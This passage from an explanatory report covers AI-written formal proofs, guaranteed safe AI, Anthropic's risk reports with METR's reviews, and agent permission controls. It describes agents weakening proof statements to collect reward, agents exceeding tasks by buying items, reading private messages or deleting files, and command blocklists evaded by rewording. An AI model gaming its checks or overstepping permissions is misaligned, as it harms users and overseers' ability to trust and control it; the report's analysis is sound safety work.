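The household can also suffer harm without anyone breaking the limit. The agent might send $95 to a fraudster posing as the gas company. The owner could add a list of approved payees and prove that the gate enforces it, but the agent might still pay the real gas company twice and leave nothing for the pharmacy. A gate that refused every payment would satisfy the specification, but the electricity company would eventually cut the household off. The owner could add rules against some of these harms, but only after somebody had thought of them.

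### From one kernel to 123 libraries

For a long time, very few projects had the resources for proofs about real software. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can do). Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe its proof as showing that about 8,700 lines of code do exactly what the specification requires for every input. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or about 23 lines for each line of code.

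In October 2026 Anthropic and the start-up Theorem announced proofs about 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of reusable code that programmers build into other software. All 123 are part of OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests libraries by fuzzing, or feeding them huge numbers of odd inputs and watching for crashes. Each test has an entry point, a small program that hands the input to the library.

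The two companies turned these tests into theorems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the property: for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. A memory-safety error occurs when a program accesses memory it should not, which attackers often exploit. An assertion is a check that programmers wrote into the code. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proofs in a few weeks, and the core of the proof assistant Rocq checked them.

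The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so no tester could try them all. Suppose a fuzzer ran a trillion random inputs without a crash. By the rule of three, fewer than about three in a trillion inputs of that kind would cause one. That would be very reassuring if the library received only random inputs, but an attacker needs just one bad input and searches for it deliberately. The proof also covers inputs that an attacker chooses.

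Some of the programs did crash, so Claude had to patch them before it could prove them crash-free. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that some of the bugs had gone undetected for years. Finding them was useful in itself, but these proofs cover only the patched code, so anyone still running the old version gets no guarantee. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, along with specifications for the ones it could not prove, and has invited others to check the work.

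Comparing the few weeks spent on 123 libraries with the 20 person-years spent on the seL4 kernel overstates the reduction in work, because the newer proofs establish much less. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what it should, while the newer ones show that programs don't crash. A library that displayed a medical scan with left and right reversed could still satisfy the newer theorem. The few weeks are also calendar time rather than working time, and Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the output at a billion lines of Rocq.

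The guarantee also holds only inside a model of a particular computer. EconoTimes reports that the model has a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory, a mathematical version of Linux, and programs that do one thing at a time. Most phones and laptops have other processors, which need different machine code, so the theorems do not directly cover the copies that most people run. Even so, Keles explains that working with machine code removes the need to trust the compiler, the program that translates what programmers write into instructions for the processor. This matters because compilers have many bugs.

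In November 2026, Google DeepMind came closer to everyday use with proofs about software behind the messaging app Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) works with unmodified code and with AArch64, machine code for ARM processors. The proofs include forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys still cannot read earlier messages. They cover a small test program for one-to-one messaging rather than the whole Signal library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

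AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proof depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that the checker cannot verify. An outsider therefore needs to examine only those lines, about one for every 250 lines of proof, but a mistake in them would do the most damage.

### Mistakes the checker cannot catch

A checker confirms that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but it cannot confirm that the model matches the real program or that the specification is what people wanted. Tolmach and Klaus collect cases in which AI got the model or the specification wrong. They write for Runtime Verification, a company that specialises in this kind of work and has an interest in telling customers they still need experts, but the cases are specific enough to judge on their merits.

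In one study, researchers asked Claude to describe how the database Etcd keeps its copies in agreement. Etcd uses a published method called Raft, and Claude more or less reproduced the description in the appendix of the original Raft paper. That description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for matching the real code.

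In another case, translation into formal language made a false statement provable. Researchers gave an AI translator the deliberately false statement that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The translator's formal version specified that x was a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. In logic, anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the checker would accept a proof that the answer is 51.

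The same thing could happen to the household's spending limit if an AI added the assumption that the agent never asks for more than remains in the weekly budget. The theorem "spending never exceeds $100" would then be true even of a gate that checks nothing. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an AI agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug. Having a second AI review the statement helps only partly, because AI judges in one study they cite missed a quarter of the faulty specifications.

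Keles wants people to name the property that was proved instead of calling software "formally verified". This would be an improvement, because "nobody can make this gate send more than $100 a week" prompts readers to ask questions that they wouldn't ask about "this payment system is verified".

### Guaranteed safe AI

A more ambitious proposal would extend guarantees from ordinary software to what an AI system does in the world. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a guaranteed safe system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, and they require three components to produce it:

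- A world model describes how the system's surroundings behave and respond to its actions.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier establishes that the system meets the specification, provided that the world model is right. The result may be a full proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

The household's gate needed almost no world model because the proof involved only a tally and some amounts. A proof that the family can always afford its medicine would need a model that includes wages, prices, late bills and the habits of fraudsters.

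A little probability shows how much then depends on the world model. Let ε be the proved upper limit on the chance of a violation if the model is right, and δ the chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters. The overall chance of a violation is then at most

ε + δ

If ε is one in a million and δ is one in a hundred, the total is about one in a hundred. Improving the proof until ε is one in a billion would hardly change the total. δ cannot be calculated from the proof, so somebody has to estimate it from evidence about the world, much as Waymo has to show that its human benchmark is fair.

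Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a model that covers every effect relevant to the specification, not a complete model of the world. Where feasible, they also want it to err on the side of caution by allowing for more possibilities than will occur. This caution lowers δ but makes the system less useful. For example, a driverless car that assumed any pedestrian might step into the road at any moment would rarely exceed walking pace.

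The main public test of these ideas is a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. Dalrymple led the programme at first, and Nora Ammann leads it now. It began in 2024 to show that the most advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. Its founders hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act in the world only through a verified "gatekeeper".

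Those aims have changed. In an interview published in November (ARIA, 2025), the programme's leadership said it had cancelled the planned machine-learning phase because AI companies would probably develop most of the necessary abilities anyway, and because ARIA would more likely than not have chosen none of the applicants. In the programme's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann moves the £18 million set aside for that phase into tools for writing and checking proofs. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and will end in late 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* also announces £22 million for eight projects to test whether AI can help prove things about software and hardware in real use, including software for containing AI agents.

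This is a retreat from the strongest version of the proposal, which would guarantee what powerful AI does, to a version that uses AI to secure the systems around it. The stated reasons concern the pace of AI and the state of international politics, so the change is not evidence that the original idea was mathematically impossible. But nobody has demonstrated such a guarantee for a general-purpose AI system.

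### Proofs about neural networks

A neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Researchers can prove facts about small networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University studied 45 networks from a prototype system that advises unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. They proved that one of these networks advises a strong right turn if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left.

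Each network had five inputs, five outputs and 300 internal units in six layers, with about 13,000 parameters in total. A unit either passes on a signal or outputs zero, so there are 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, combinations of active and inactive units. Within any one combination, the network reduces to simple algebra. There are too many combinations to examine one by one, but the method was able to rule out most of them without doing so.

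Researchers have since proved properties of image classifiers with millions of parameters. They typically prove only that, for one particular picture, no tiny change to the pixels will change the label. A language model with a trillion parameters is about 75 million times the size of the aircraft networks.

Ammann hopes to get further with certificates, which are mathematical objects that are hard to find but much easier to check. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which gives every state of a machine a number, rather like its energy. If the number always falls until the machine reaches a stable state, the machine must settle down. An AI could search for such a function for a neural network that helps run a power grid, and a small checker could confirm the result. Ammann presents this approach as promising where proofs may otherwise be out of reach, but not as something engineers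 can already do for a whole grid.

For language models, the lack of a formal definition of harm may be a bigger obstacle than size. The aircraft theorem was possible because "near" and "from the left" translate into distances and angles. Nobody has a comparable definition, in terms of strings of words, of advice that would harm the reader, so a verifier would have nothing to check even with unlimited computing power.

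### Harm that nobody can write down

Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, makes the general point that "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify". The warning carries some weight because Wayne teaches formal methods for a living and is enthusiastic about them. Keles compares a database to a car's engine, which engineers can describe precisely, and a user interface to its seat, for which there are guidelines and tastes but no formula. Correctness gets harder to define as software gets closer to people, and most of the harm discussed in this report is to people.

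In the acne pilot in Utah, programmers could probably prove that the system refuses every patient whose form gives an age under 18. Parents care about whether anyone under 18 receives a prescription. Programmers could not prove that no one does, because a 16-year-old can type a different age and the software has no access to the real one.

Waymo's January 2026 school bus incident, in which a remote worker gave a wrong answer, illustrates the same problem with world models. If engineers had modelled the car, the bus and the children but assumed that remote workers always answer correctly, they could have produced a valid proof that the car would wait.

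Defenders of formal methods can accept all this and still use proofs to verify the software around the AI model, leaving the model itself unproved. The household's gate works this way. So does an arrangement Ammann describes for physical systems, in which a monitor switches from the main controller to a simpler backup when something looks wrong. Engineers then prove that the combined system stays within safe limits, even if the main controller is a neural network that nobody fully understands.

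The reply is convincing when an agent can do harm only through a few actions that the gate controls. If an agent can lose money only through the gate, a $100 limit caps the loss at $100, whatever the agent's faults. The same approach works for limits on which files an agent may delete or which accounts it may open. It helps much less with a chatbot, which can do harm through the very text it is supposed to produce. A verified filter could block a fixed list of phrases, but no list could include every way of encouraging a desperate person to give up.

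### Who should check the specification

As machines take over writing proofs, people's trust has to rest on the specification and its assumptions, which Ammann regards as the parts humans most need to understand and audit. The maker cannot be the only one to do so. For example, a payment company naturally thinks of the losses it would be liable for, but it may not think of the pensioner whose heating goes off because the gate refused a large winter bill.

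A protection body, such as a consumer group or a council of the people affected, could examine these choices without reading the proof, because the checker has already verified it. The body would need to ask whether everyone would be all right if the system did the worst thing the specification allows. Someone who has cared for a parent with dementia may answer that better than a mathematician. A single scenario in which the system follows the specification and still seriously harms someone is enough to show that the specification is incomplete.

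The body would need technical help. The 26,000 trusted lines in the Signal project would fill about 650 pages at 40 lines a page, in a notation that few people can read. An independent expert would have to translate the rule and its assumptions into plain language and be accountable for the translation. Otherwise the council might approve "never spends more than $100 a week" while the formal version contained an extra assumption that made it worthless. Software could also generate examples of behaviour that the rule permits, so that members can react to cases instead of formulas.

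Ammann also wants methods that help diverse groups deliberate over acceptable risks and that combine their preferences when they disagree. ARIA has funded six teams to work on how specifications relate to social values. A tenant who fears eviction may want a high spending limit, while one who has lost savings to a fraudster wants a low one. The choice is up to the tenants, though mathematics can show what each limit guarantees.

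Finally, the body has to know that the proof applies to the program people are using. An expert can compare a digital fingerprint of the verified program with one taken from the running system. If the company later changes the program, the fingerprints will no longer match. The body should then be able to suspend its approval until the company supplies a new proof.

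## Anthropic's risk report and the outside review that found its evidence inadequate

Nobody can write an exact specification for a general-purpose language model, so frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable ones, use tests and judgement to argue that their models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) makes such an argument about AI that does research and development (R&D) by itself. It rates the risk of a catastrophe from this as "very low" for Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model.

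METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, reviewed the argument and some of the private material behind it. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this.

### The argument as a tree

Anthropic worries that AI able to do nearly all the work of researchers could speed up a technology so much that power shifts suddenly within or between countries. If the AI had dangerous goals, it might also use the new technology to pursue them. AI research is a particular concern because faster progress there could lead to many other risks. Anthropic wrote that the stakes in this category could be higher than in any other in the report, perhaps several times higher. The report has five pages on this category and 45 on sabotage by AI models.

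Laid out as a safety case, the five pages look like this:

- Claim: the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating R&D in any field is very low.
  - Sub-claim: Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, the point of fully automating AI research. Evidence: tests of software and research skills, a survey of 16 technical staff, and charts of how fast Anthropic's models have improved.
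  - Sub-claim: AI research works as an early warning for other fields, such as robotics or cyberwarfare. Evidence: Anthropic understands AI research best.
  - Sub-claim: a model that cannot fully automate R&D poses little risk of this kind. Evidence: none beyond Anthropic's belief that inability is "sufficient".
  - Sub-claim: Anthropic's other models are weaker. Evidence: its comparison of their general capabilities.

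The main claim depends entirely on the model lacking certain abilities. Anthropic left out how people use the model and how it behaves because it thought this lack of ability was enough for the time being. If the first sub-claim fails, the safeguards cannot support the main claim, because for this risk they consisted mostly of monitoring for new abilities and dangerous goals.

### Why the argument came down to 16 employees

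Developers usually test whether a model is unable to do a dangerous task by giving it an easier one. For example, a model that can't fix a small research program can't run a laboratory. But if the model succeeds at the easier task, the tester can no longer use the test to argue that the model is safe, and still doesn't know whether it can do the dangerous task.

Most of Anthropic's tests had reached this point. In one internal set of tasks, the model had to improve machine-learning code and train small models, and Opus 4.6 got full or nearly full marks on most of them. It scored 0.613 on another set, which included scaled-down versions of projects Anthropic's researchers had worked on. The designer of that set had judged that a model scoring below 0.6 could not match an entry-level researcher.

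The model still failed more than half of the hardest problems in a public software test, solving 21.24 of 45 on average. This was weak reassurance, because the problems were well-defined and had clear criteria for success, and Anthropic thought Opus 4.6 might be approaching the level of entry-level staff on such tasks. The charts of past progress looked fairly steady, but Anthropic had "low confidence" in them. Anthropic acknowledged in the technical document released with the model that most of its automated evaluations "no longer provide useful evidence" for ruling out dangerous autonomy (quoted in lifearchitect, 2026, *The Memo*).

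The remaining evidence was a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether it was more than 50% likely that better tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it act) could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. According to the report, none of them believed the model met this threshold.

The respondents also said that the model could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself, didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities, and was poor at revising its plans when it learned something new. These comments may be better evidence than the tally, because they describe specific failures that an outsider could look for.

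### What sixteen answers of "under 50%" can show

Anthropic shared the questionnaire privately with METR. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the lowest available answer to the crucial question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

All 16 employees would have chosen that answer if they had each privately put the chance at 40%, and also if they had each put it at one in a thousand. Anthropic would have published the same result in both cases, although the first estimate makes the ability 400 times as likely as the second.

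Anthropic's argument does have some margin, because replacing a beginner is much easier than automating a whole laboratory. The risk can be written as a product:

P(catastrophe) = P(can replace a beginner) × P(can automate all R&D, given that) × P(catastrophe, given that)

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the last two probabilities is one in ten. If the first is 40%, the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 250. If the first is one in a thousand, the risk is 1 in 100,000. Anthropic didn't say what probability it meant by "very low", but a 1 in 250 chance of a disaster that could include humanity losing control of civilisation would surely be too high. A survey answer of "under 50%" is consistent with both cases, and would be even if a thousand employees gave it. METR accordingly rated the small sample a minor issue and the coarse answers a significant one.

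The rule of three doesn't make the result adequate evidence about the model, because 16 opinions about one model are not 16 independent trials of it. With no "yes" among 16 people, the rule only gives an upper limit of about 19% (17% if calculated exactly) on the share of similar employees who would say yes.

A better approach is to ask how surprising a unanimous "unlikely" would be if the model really had the ability. By Bayes' rule,

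odds after the survey = odds before × P(unanimous, if able) / P(unanimous, if not able)

Someone who initially sees a 10% chance that the model could replace a beginner, or odds of 1 to 9, would need the survey to cut those odds by a factor of 111 to reach one in a thousand, or 1 to 999. Even if staff were certain to agree that a model without this ability lacked it, the chance of them wrongly agreeing that a model with the ability lacked it would have to be less than 1%. If that chance were 30%, the survey would lower the 10% only to about 3%.

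The 30% figure is invented, but there are good reasons to doubt that the true figure was below 1%. The 16 people worked for the same company, and some of their experience was with unfinished versions of the model. They were also forecasting what it could do with tools that nobody had built yet. METR's experience running randomised trials of AI's effect on software developers' productivity made it sceptical that people give well-calibrated probabilities in such surveys.

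METR thought the wording could also lead employees to understate what the model could do, because the crucial question was in a table whose heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

### The five who first answered otherwise

The answers became unanimous only after Anthropic contacted the five of the 16 who had originally chosen something other than "unlikely". Anthropic reported that these five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

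Five of the 16, or 31%, answered that way. If the 16 had been a random sample of technical staff, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all technical staff who would have given that answer would be about 11% to 59%. Anthropic chose people from a range of roles rather than at random, so the interval is only a rough guide, but even its low end is well above zero.

Anthropic asked only the people whose answers implied more risk what they had meant. Asking is sensible when a question is confusing, but asking selectively can bias the results. If three of the other 11 had also misread the question, imagining a harder threshold than Anthropic intended, their errors would have stayed in the results while errors that implied more risk were removed. METR saw only summaries of these conversations. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, and it rated this issue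 minor.

One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and its report counted the missing answer as negative. METR proposed a more accurate summary, in which 15 participants put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer.

### The other branches

Better survey data would not have been enough, because METR also found gaps further down the argument tree. It thought AI research probably did give good early warning for other fields, but wanted an argument for this, perhaps one comparing AI with human experts in several sciences.

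The outside review's greater concern was the assumption that only full automation is dangerous. AI might do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction of research. Suppose a project takes one week to plan and nine weeks to carry out. If AI cuts the nine weeks to 0.9, the project takes 1.9 weeks instead of ten, and research goes more than five times as fast without full automation. Sixteen accurate answers about replacing an entry-level employee would not rule out this speedup.

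### A true conclusion without adequate evidence

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied substantially on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of the model. The public had also been using Opus 4.6 for months, and nobody had credibly reported that it was substantially automating any dangerous science. Anthropic's private material helped, especially its examples of the model's mistakes, but METR said it would still have needed the outside evidence. With only the original report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

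Even when everyone agrees about the risk, a true conclusion still needs an adequate argument, partly because of timing. Months of uneventful public use provide evidence about a model only after people have been exposed to it, which is too late to help anyone decide whether to release it.

A weak method that gives the right answer for one model can also give the wrong answer for the next. If Anthropic had given staff the same questionnaire about a model with a 40% chance of replacing a beginner, well-informed employees would all have chosen "unlikely" again. By the time METR finished, Anthropic already had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and neither the February report's claim nor METR's agreement extended to it.

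To address its objections, METR suggested that the staff survey add an answer such as "very unlikely (<1% chance)" or let staff write any percentage. It also asked for neutral wording, more respondents and a clearer account of how long each had used the model. It wanted Anthropic to report measures that might rise before a dangerous ability appears, such as the efficiency of its algorithms or its spending on AI research.

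### The terms of the review

METR began its official review on 6 March 2026, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and delivered its final text on 27 April. The review came out in May. A small METR team could read a private supplement, which included the survey questions and an internal review of the report, and ask Anthropic's staff questions in a shared chat channel. The team also had Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions from an earlier review.

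In exchange, METR worked under a mutual nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic could veto the whole review. It could also remove sensitive information before publication, and METR could tell readers if it did, but Anthropic removed nothing.

A veto can distort the public record even if a company never uses it, because the reviewer knows the company may block a review that is too harsh. This is less of a worry here because Anthropic let METR say publicly that the review was under way, so people would have noticed if no review had appeared, and because the published review was unflattering. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

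Anthropic's response to the criticism led METR to write two versions of its review. One covers the report as it stood on 27 April, and the other allows for two changes that METR expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic would disclose the missing survey answer and add the word "modest", which the questionnaire had used, to its description of the improvements in scaffolding. These changes would make the summary more honest, but the lowest answer would still be "under 50%". On its website, METR recommends the original version.

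METR had no power to keep Opus 4.6 off the market, and the model had already been on sale for weeks when the review began. As an outside reviewer, METR checked Anthropic's evidence and found it inadequate, but this had no consequences for the product.

### Why arguments from inability expire

Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Security Institute have set out a more explicit version of this kind of argument for cyberattacks. *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI* starts from risk models, which describe how someone could do harm with the system. The developer derives proxy tasks from each risk model to stand in for the real attack, sets the test conditions, and links the results to the main claim.

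For example, a developer might worry that a criminal with little training could use a model to break into a hospital's network. The proxy task could be breaking into a practice network with weaker defences. If the model fails even with good tools and many attempts, it would probably fail against the hospital too. A critic can then dispute particular steps, perhaps arguing that the practice network was harder to break into than some real hospitals' networks or that the testers gave up too early. Setting out the argument in Anthropic's report this way would have shown that no step connected "cannot fully automate research" to "cannot dangerously accelerate it".

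Writing the argument more carefully does not make it last longer, because the developer can infer safety only from what a model fails to do, and newer models fail less. In June METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the existing trend. In September, for Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. By November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities were also getting harder to measure.

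Testers can write harder tasks, but this gets slower as models improve. To confirm that a task takes a skilled person a month, somebody has to spend about a month doing it, and a new model may come out in the meantime. Losing the tests also makes outsiders more dependent on the developer, because anyone with access to a model can repeat a test that it fails, but a survey of the company's own staff is much harder to repeat.

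An inability argument should therefore state which result would invalidate it and what will replace it. Anthropic partly did this in February, when it wrote that its reports would have to become more comprehensive if it grew less confident that Opus 4.6 lacked the ability. METR agreed.

### What safety engineers object to

Some specialists think there is a more fundamental problem than ageing tests. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) accuse AI researchers of borrowing the safety case's name and reputation while leaving out much of the method. Habli, whose definition of safety appears at the start of this report, works in the older tradition of safety engineering.

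In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start a safety case when they begin designing a system and update it until they retire the system. They identify hazards, decide how much risk is acceptable, and change the design to reduce it. Safety cases for frontier AI mostly justify deploying a finished model. Feakins and colleagues write that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Tests such as firing birds at an engine are one step among many.

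They also criticise the cyber template itself. It puts evidence directly beneath the claim that the AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", without an argument to connect the two. To a safety engineer, that argument is the most important part. The claim's wording is also too strong, because no set of failed attacks can rule out all risk.

They also argue more broadly that AI researchers justify safety cases by citing the record of such cases in dangerous industries, but that this record doesn't support safety cases that leave out the methods used in those industries. Without those methods, the document may become what engineers call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made.

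Defenders of the AI approach have a partial answer. The cyber template was presented as a proof of concept, meant to bring hidden arguments into the open for discussion, and it has done that well enough for Feakins and colleagues to find fault with a particular claim. Developers of frontier models also have to rely more on tests of the finished product than aircraft engineers do, because an engineer chooses the strength of a wing, whereas developers often find out what a model can do only after training it. Feakins and colleagues accept that the field is new and that its tests could be a useful part of a full safety case.

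Developers could defend the choices they make before and during training, such as what data to leave out, how much of the research to hand over to AI, and when to stop a training run for checks. Anthropic's February argument about automated research included almost nothing of this kind. If the company had also shown that it could notice and halt a dangerous acceleration, the whole claim could have held even if the first branch of the tree failed.

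### The August report

Anthropic's next *Risk Report* (2026) appeared in August and covered its models up to 15 July. It rated the risk from automated research as "low", up from "very low" in the February table. It also updated the threshold for the automation of AI research. The company now watches for automation doubling the pace of AI progress, which it treats as an early warning. This partly meets METR's objection about full automation, because the pace could double while people still do some of the work.

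Anthropic had also found a test on which its models could still improve. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes CoBench, which measures how many problems from the company's past work a model can trace to their cause, excluding those Mythos Preview solves reliably. An internal model called Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate a model able to replace its research staff. Three more gains of the same size would pass that mark, so models may soon score too high on this test for it to be useful, as they did on the earlier ones.

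Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not intend to release Model 2. This may well be prudent, but it removes one kind of evidence that METR used in the spring, because the public cannot report what a model is doing if only Anthropic's staff can use it.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products and systems. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in a confidential version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two.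 METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

The 1.5% gap between 1.97 and 2 is much too small to matter when the measurement is this uncertain. Like the February survey, "Not yet by a factor of 2" turns an uncertain quantity into a yes-or-no answer and gives only the reassuring side. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Outside review had become more formal by this time, but it still came after publication. On 29 April, two days after METR delivered its review of the February argument, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers (Anthropic 2026, policy history). According to Mowshowitz, the Trust had not requested a review by the time the August report came out.

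METR later reviewed two sections of the report. For the October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic again held a veto. METR had much wider access to private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which followed on 5 November. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

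METR could share that conclusion freely, but not most of the evidence behind it. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the wider study METR published the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers, which is a serious reason because the danger under discussion is AI progress becoming too fast. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what kinds are missing. In the spring, anyone could see why a survey with "under 50%" as its lowest answer was weak. Readers of the November assessment have to rely much more on METR's judgement, and METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

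## AI agents: approvals, permissions and the user's power to stop

Few users of Anthropic's models will read its risk reports, but many have some control because they decide what a model may do on their computers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. If a chatbot wrongly advises someone to delete a folder, the person can still decide not to, but an agent can delete the folder itself.

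An agent works in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software around it carries out the action and returns the result, and the model chooses the next one. A long task can take hundreds of rounds. The user can set limits before the agent starts, approve or refuse individual actions, read a record of what happened, interrupt the work, and reverse it afterwards.

### Limits set beforehand

Limits keep an agent away from things its task doesn't require, such as the user's bank account. They are reliable only if something other than the model enforces them. If the user types "Don't touch my tax folder" into the chat, the model will usually comply. A setting that denies access to the folder works even when the model doesn't comply, and programmers can sometimes prove that the setting will hold, as with the household's payment gate.

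*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 56 of them, the model had not followed an explicit instruction. In 28 reports, instructions were lost during compaction, when the software replaces a conversation that has grown too long for the model with a shorter version. A better model would not have helped in these cases, because a model can't follow an instruction that is missing from the text it receives.

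Enforced limits can fail too. Many products block dangerous commands by their wording, but a rule against "rm", the usual command for deleting files, doesn't stop a short Python program from deleting the same file. A tester can measure this by attempting a forbidden action in many ways and counting how often it succeeds. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a program that sorts an agent's tools into plain categories such as spending and deleting. When a simulated user banned a category, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools in that category.

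An agent can also go beyond its task without exceeding its permissions. Several of the software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents doing this inside the permitted workspace.

### Approving single actions

An approval prompt gives the user a chance to stop a harmful action just before it happens. To measure how well this works, a tester needs to know how often users refuse harmful actions and how often they refuse harmless ones, because a user who refused everything would score perfectly on the first measure.

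Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate alone doesn't show whether users read the prompts carefully, since nearly all the actions could be harmless. To find out, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

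The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so people protecting their own files may do better. The decline over a session looks like fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline compares different testers. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start.

People were much more alert in Yan's study, in which 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of these seven. They had few prompts to read, all in plain language. They also had less reason to refuse some actions, such as a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which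 nearly nine in ten allowed. The two studies are therefore not directly comparable, but people probably judge a few clear questions better than a long series of technical ones. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of permission prompts, although some users who reject a plan probably just want a different one.

Standing rules did not help, although Yan expected them to. Thirty-five participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, 20 percentage points less than the people who approved each action individually (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Yan added some people to this group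 after random assignment had ended, so the comparison is a little weaker than a fully randomised one.

Participants felt highly in control under every design, including the one that blocked least. A maker therefore can't treat users' reports of feeling in control as proof that they control an agent.

Sometimes even a careful reader can't tell from the prompt whether to approve an action. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, an agent asks to run an ordinary build command on a project that contains a hidden malicious component. The command then reads the user's login keys, but the prompt shows only the command. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that judging an action may also require information from outside it. It may be fine to save a salary list to a shared folder, or to make that folder public, but doing both publishes everyone's pay.

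### A thousand actions, two of them harmful

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which two are harmful. One product asks the user about all of them, and the user soon stops reading. Another asks only about the 20 that its software ranks as riskiest, and the user reads those carefully. If r is the chance that a harmful action triggers a prompt and c is the chance that the user then refuses it, the expected number of harmful actions stopped is

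2 × r × c

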